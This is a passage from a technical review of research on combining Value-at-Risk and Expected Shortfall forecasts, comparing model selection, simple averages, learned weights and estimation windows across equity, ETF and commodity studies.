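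Suppose returns are normal, the good models in each pool give the correct 2.5% VaR of −1.96%, and the simple ones understate it by 25%, at −1.47%. The equal-weighted average of the six models then has a VaR of −1.80% and an expected tick loss 1.5% above the minimum. With nine simple methods out of 90, the average VaR is −1.91% and the expected tick loss is only 0.1% above the minimum. Selection avoids this excess loss if it picks one of the good models.

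Selection is also more reliable with fewer candidates, because fewer methods can come first by luck. If all methods were equally good and the errors in their past scores were independent and normal, the best of six would look 1.3 standard errors better than average by chance, and the best of 90 would look 2.5 standard errors better. Real scores are correlated, so the actual figures are lower, but there are still more chances to choose badly from the large pool.

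Relative-score and minimum-score weights did better than both. They can reduce the weight on poor methods without relying on a single method. In the pool of six, however, they beat selection by only 0.2 and 0.4 points.

Taylor and Wang also ranked the 20 rules on each index and loss function, with 1 as the best. In the pool of six, the simple average was still slightly ahead of selection on this measure, with an average rank of 11.0 against 12.1. Selection must have won by large margins where it won. In the pool of 90, relative-score weights also had a higher skill score than the simple average but a worse average rank, 10.7 against 9.2. The skill score suits anyone who cares about large improvements in a few markets, while the average rank suits anyone who wants a rule that usually does well.

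The average result across the five loss functions also depends on which functions are included. The rules differed most on a score that contains squared VaR and ES forecasts, which gives volatile periods more influence on the average. For the joint score based on the asymmetric Laplace distribution, the percentage gain depends on the units of the returns. Expressing returns as fractions instead of percentages adds a constant to that score, so the same absolute improvement becomes a different percentage.

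Taylor and Wang also used judgement to choose the smaller pools, picking methods they considered accurate and diverse. They dropped GARCH models with normal shocks because these were less accurate than the versions with skewed Student-t shocks. The results for six methods show what a well-chosen pool can achieve, but a risk manager in 2015 might not have picked the same six.

### What shorter estimation windows changed

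Taylor and Wang repeated the comparison with 900-day windows for both the models and the combinations. The test days and the historical-simulation benchmark stayed the same, so the skill scores are directly comparable with those above.

| Rule | 90 methods | 27 methods | 14 methods | 6 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past best method | 14.9 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| Simple average | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
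| Median | 15.1 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| Average of distributions | 16.0 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Relative score | 15.7 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Minimum score | 15.7 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Minimum score, ridge penalty | 15.2 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 17.1 |

Every rule improved. The simple average has no weights to estimate, so its gains of 0.9 to 1.7 points came entirely from better individual forecasts. In the pool of six, selection gained 2.6 points and relative-score weights gained 2.7, while the simple average gained 1.6. The larger gains could come from weights that adapted faster, or from larger improvements in the models that these rules already favoured. Both windows changed together, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

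The shorter window may have helped because the market fall of March 2020 made up twice as large a share of 900 days as of 1,800, and so would have had more influence on the fitted models. The evidence on bias partly fits this explanation. With 1,800-day windows, dropping the mildest forecasts before averaging improved the skill score in every pool, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. With 900-day windows, it raised the score by 0.1 in three pools and lowered it by 0.3 in the fourth, as if the forecasts were no longer too mild. But averaging the distributions, which also tends to give a more extreme VaR, still scored a full point higher than the simple average in the pool of 90. Dropping forecasts may instead have helped less because 900 days, with only 22 or 23 expected exceedances, are too few to choose how many to drop.

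These results differ from those of Gallo and colleagues, whose simplest model improved at the 1% level as the window grew from 500 to 2,000 days. Their model estimated the tail using tick loss alone, and at their lower coverage level it had far fewer exceedances to fit. The best window seems to depend on the model, the coverage level and the period.

With the shorter windows, selection did better than the simple average in every pool except the largest, where the two performed almost equally. Selection also beat three of the trimmed means in the pool of 90. In the pool of six, selection had an average rank of 6.5, compared with 11.3 for the simple average, so both measures favour selection here.

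Relative-score weights, which have one parameter, scored at least as high as minimum-score weights in all four pools. With 1,800-day windows, minimum-score weights had scored higher in all four. One would expect this if estimating extra parameters requires more exceedances.

### What the confidence sets could distinguish

Taylor and Wang calculated 75% model confidence sets for the pool of 90 with 1,800-day windows, one for each combination of six indices and five loss functions. Of these 30 sets, the simple average and minimum-score weights each appeared in 27, relative-score weights in 26 and selection in 18. These results do not distinguish between the best combinations, and even selection was often not significantly worse. The sets do not cover the smaller pools or shorter windows, so they don't show whether selection's lead there was more than noise.

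The 30 results are also far from independent, because the five loss functions score the same forecasts on the same days and all six markets went through the pandemic crash.

The dropped-forecast average and the average of distributions each appeared in only 24 sets, although both had better skill scores and ranks than the simple average. This can happen because the test divides each loss difference by its standard error, so it can eliminate a rule that is slightly but consistently worse and keep one that is worse by a larger but noisier margin.

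For one of He and Rachev's portfolios, the 90% confidence set excluded a mixture whose average joint score was only 0.00014 worse than that of an almost identical mixture, but it kept historical simulation. A risk manager who used the set as a list of good models would wrongly drop the mixture.

### Equal and learned weights for two correlation estimates

He and Rachev tested a much smaller pool, with two members, over a longer period of 3,772 days from January 2011 to December 2025. They forecast the 2.5% VaR and ES of four portfolios of exchange-traded funds. The simplest held 60% US shares and 40% bonds, and the others added foreign shares, corporate bonds or real estate.

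The pool combined two estimates of the correlations between the funds. The slow estimate weighted the last 756 days equally. The fast one gave more weight to recent days, using the RiskMetrics decay of 0.94. Both used the same GARCH volatility for each fund and the same Student-t tail.

Correlation determines how much diversification lowers a portfolio's risk. He and Rachev's simulations use daily volatilities of 1.2% for shares and 0.7% for bonds. With these volatilities, normal returns and portfolio weights of 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, the 2.5% VaR is −1.35% if the correlation is −0.3 and −1.66% if it is +0.3. Averaging the two correlations gives a correlation of zero and a VaR of −1.51%.

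The average of the two VaRs is also −1.51%, so mixing the inputs and averaging the outputs give almost the same result here. The two forecasts share their volatility and tail estimates, which is a more important difference from an ordinary pool. Mixing can cancel errors in the correlation but not in those estimates. The results therefore provide little evidence about pools of complete risk models that differ in their volatility equations or tails.

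He and Rachev report each comparison relative to the learned weights. The table's results for equal mixing come from subtracting these differences and are in thousandths of a point of the joint score. Negative numbers mean that equal mixing scored better.

| Portfolio | Against the slow estimate | Against the fast estimate | Against a fixed weight chosen in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds | −31.2 | +5.8 | +6.9 |
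| With foreign shares | −13.2 | −4.5 | −7.0 |
| With corporate bonds | −5.6 | −6.3 | −5.6 |
| With small companies and real estate | +2.2 | −11.9 | +2.2 |

Equal mixing beat both estimates for two portfolios. For the other two, it came much closer to the better estimate than to the worse one. The fast estimate was better for the first portfolio and the slow one for the last, so always using the same estimate would have been clearly worse than equal mixing for at least one portfolio.

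A short record can lead to a poor choice of fixed weight. He and Rachev chose each portfolio's weight using 252 days, in which about six exceedances were expected. The weight on the fast estimate was 90% for the first portfolio and 15%, 0% and 0% for the others. These weights did better than equal weights for only two of the four portfolios. For the portfolio with foreign shares, the fixed weight favoured the slow estimate, but the fast one did better over the next fifteen years.

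With normal returns, an 11% error in the volatility behind both VaR and ES raises the expected joint score by about 0.03, similar to the largest difference in the table. A 5% error raises it by 0.006. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than their uncertainty. He and Rachev give 95% intervals for the differences under learned weights, which produced nearly the same forecasts. Only the intervals for the differences corresponding to −31.2 and −11.9 in the table exclude zero.

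Boosted decision trees set the learned weights, using twelve features to predict which estimate would score better. The features included recent volatility, the disagreement between the two correlation estimates and their recent scores. For the portfolio of shares and bonds, the learned weights improved the joint score by 0.0017 over equal mixing, with a 95% interval from a 0.0002 deterioration to a 0.0035 improvement. The gain is equivalent to removing a volatility error of less than 3%. Across four portfolios and three estimation windows, one interval favoured the learned weights and one favoured equal mixing, but neither result remained significant after adjustment for the twelve comparisons.

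This near-tie resulted partly from how the method sets weights. The rule divides the predicted score difference by its historical standard deviation and converts the result into a weight between zero and one. Daily scores are so noisy that these scaled predictions were tiny, so the weights stayed close to 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.018 to 0.031. The learned forecasts were therefore almost the same as those from equal mixing. The predicted score differences were also slightly less accurate than the historical average difference for all four portfolios.

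He and Rachev then tried rules whose weights could vary more freely. One rule sorted days into four market states and, for each state, chose the weight that had minimised the joint score in the past. These weights were more than thirty times as variable as those of a matched rule based on score differences, but the average score was worse for three portfolios and only slightly better for the fourth. None of the differences was significant.

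Their theory shows a further problem with using past scores to set weights. Each member of a pool can have the same expected score under two return distributions, even though the optimal weights differ. In their example, the two members' expected scores are also equal to each other, so a rule based on the score difference gives each member half the weight under both distributions. The optimal weight on one member is 0.25 under the first distribution and 0.28 under the second.

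In a simulation with normal shocks and a strong signal about tomorrow's correlation, the rule with trained trees had an expected score 0.024 above that of the best possible mixture. Replacing its predictions with the true expected score differences only reduced the gap to 0.022. The best mixture used a single estimate nearly every day, but the rule kept the weights too close to the middle.

Other recent work uses machine learning to choose or support a combination. He and Rachev cite Tetereva and Kazak (2026), who use decision trees to give VaR and ES forecasts different weights in different economic and financial regimes. They also cite Wang and co-authors (2025), who estimate the tail of the return distribution with machine learning and combine VaR and ES forecasts with penalised weights. Regime-dependent weights can correct an average that suits neither calm nor turbulent markets, but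 they divide the exceedances into smaller groups. A 1,000-day window has 25 expected exceedances at the 2.5% level, so four equally common regimes would have about six each if the forecasts were correct in every regime.

### Evidence from other pools and markets

In the nine-index study by Amendola and colleagues, the best single model sometimes beat every combination. For the S&P 500 from December 2018 to June 2022, a CAViaR model that used intraday volatility had the lowest average joint score at the 2.5% level. For the Shanghai index, a GARCH model with a different measure of intraday volatility had the lowest.

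But these winners would have been hard to identify in advance. The GARCH model that won in Shanghai failed all three tests of its exceedances there. Two versions that differed from it only in how they measured intraday volatility did much worse, with average scores of −3.06 and −2.66 compared with −3.49 for the winner. The simple average of all 32 models, which requires no knowledge of which ones are good, scored −3.43. Only six models beat it in Shanghai, and only three did on the S&P 500.

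The median's record is similar to the simple average's. After the 2008 crisis, McAleer, Jimenez-Martin and Perez-Amaral (2013) looked for a way to combine VaR forecasts that would stay reliable in any period. According to Amendola and colleagues, McAleer's team examined twelve rules: the lowest forecast, the highest, the average, and nine percentiles of the pool, including the median. In the nine-index study, the median passed all the backtests and stayed in the confidence set for three indices at each coverage level, the same as the simple average. In Taylor and Wang's results, its skill score was usually within 0.2 points of the simple average's. It led by more only in the pool of six, by 0.3 points with long windows and 0.6 with short ones. Two of those six methods were poor, and a median limits the influence of a poor minority.

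Results for commodities are less favourable to pooling. In *Comparison of the accuracy in VaR forecasting for commodities using different methods*, Lis and Chlebus (2021) forecast the VaR of gold, silver, copper, oil and gas futures over 4,157 days from 2004 to 2020. They compared five individual models with combinations ranging from simple averages to random forests and neural networks. Individual models were more accurate at the 2.5% level and combinations at the 1% level. In most cases, the best combination was either the mean or the lowest VaR in the pool.

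The success of the lowest VaR suggests that individual models tended to understate risk at the 1% level. Choosing the most cautious forecast corrects that bias without cancelling independent errors, and multiplying one model's VaR by a constant might have worked as well. The comparison also favoured combining, because Lis and Chlebus planned to count it as more accurate if at least one combination outperformed the individual models, and they had more combinations than individual models.

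Lis and Chlebus's oil data show how fragile tail evidence can be. The oil price was negative on 20 April 2020, so a logarithmic return could not be calculated. They assigned that day the lowest return from the rest of the period and the next day the highest. Both substitutions are reasonable, but they make the tick loss on one of the most important days in the sample depend on a return that was not observed.

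Ratuszny tested combinations in a case where they should in theory have helped. One forecast came from a CAViaR model based on past returns, and the other from option prices, which reflect traders' expectations of future volatility. She combined the two with a simple average, an unrestricted regression, and weights between zero and one, with and without extra emphasis on recent days. None of these improved the VaR forecasts for gold and oil, and the preferred model was the simplest version of CAViaR.

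Jeon and Taylor had used the same approach for the S&P 500 and the German DAX in 2013. According to Ratuszny, they found that the simple average and the linear combination produced better forecasts. Different sources of information therefore helped for the share indices but not for gold and oil. Option prices may have been less informative for these commodities, or the gain may have been too small to detect with so few exceedances.

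### Better average loss and steadier forecasts

Most of these studies measure average loss or calibration rather than steadiness, even though steadiness is the sense of "robust" closest to the original argument about few observations.

One extra bad day changes a simple average of forecasts by the average of its effects on the individual forecasts. If the day lowers the historical simulation forecast by 0.15 percentage points and another model's forecast by 0.05, the average falls by 0.10. The simple average is therefore steadier than the most sensitive forecast but less steady than the least sensitive one. Averaging does not steady the forecast when all the models react strongly to the same day.

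When weights are estimated, the combined VaR can change even if the individual forecasts don't. In the earlier example, one model always forecast −2.0% and another −2.5%, and a third exceedance in 250 days reversed their ranking. The table shows how this exceedance changes the combined VaR.

| Rule | VaR after two exceedances | VaR after three exceedances | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −2.25% | −2.25% | 0 |
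| Relative score, λ = 1 | −2.22% | −2.28% | 0.06 |
| Bagged selection | −2.16% | −2.29% | 0.13 |
| Relative score, λ = 10 | −2.04% | −2.46% | 0.42 |
| Past best model | −2.00% | −2.50% | 0.50 |

On a $10 million portfolio, a single exceedance raises the VaR by $50,000 under selection and by $6,000 under the first relative-score rule. These changes don't show which forecast is more accurate, because the rule that changed the VaR most would be right if the true VaR were −2.5%.

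Some papers do claim greater stability. *Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk* (2021) combines VaR forecasts at several coverage levels and derives ES from a weighted set of the combined quantiles. It reports improvements over each model and over the simple average, especially for ES, and describes its loss values as "stabilized". Steadier losses do not imply steadier forecasts, because a forecast can jump when one day enters the estimation window and still have similar average losses across markets. *Bagged Pretested Forecast Combination for Tail Risk Measures* claims that its method makes the forecasts themselves more stable. Bagging should have this effect, as the table shows.

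A researcher could measure steadiness directly by resampling past returns in blocks, re-estimating every model and weight, and comparing how much the individual and combined forecasts for the same day vary. Re-estimating the weights is essential because holding them fixed would make selection look as steady as the model it chose and would hide the jump from −2.0% to −2.5%.
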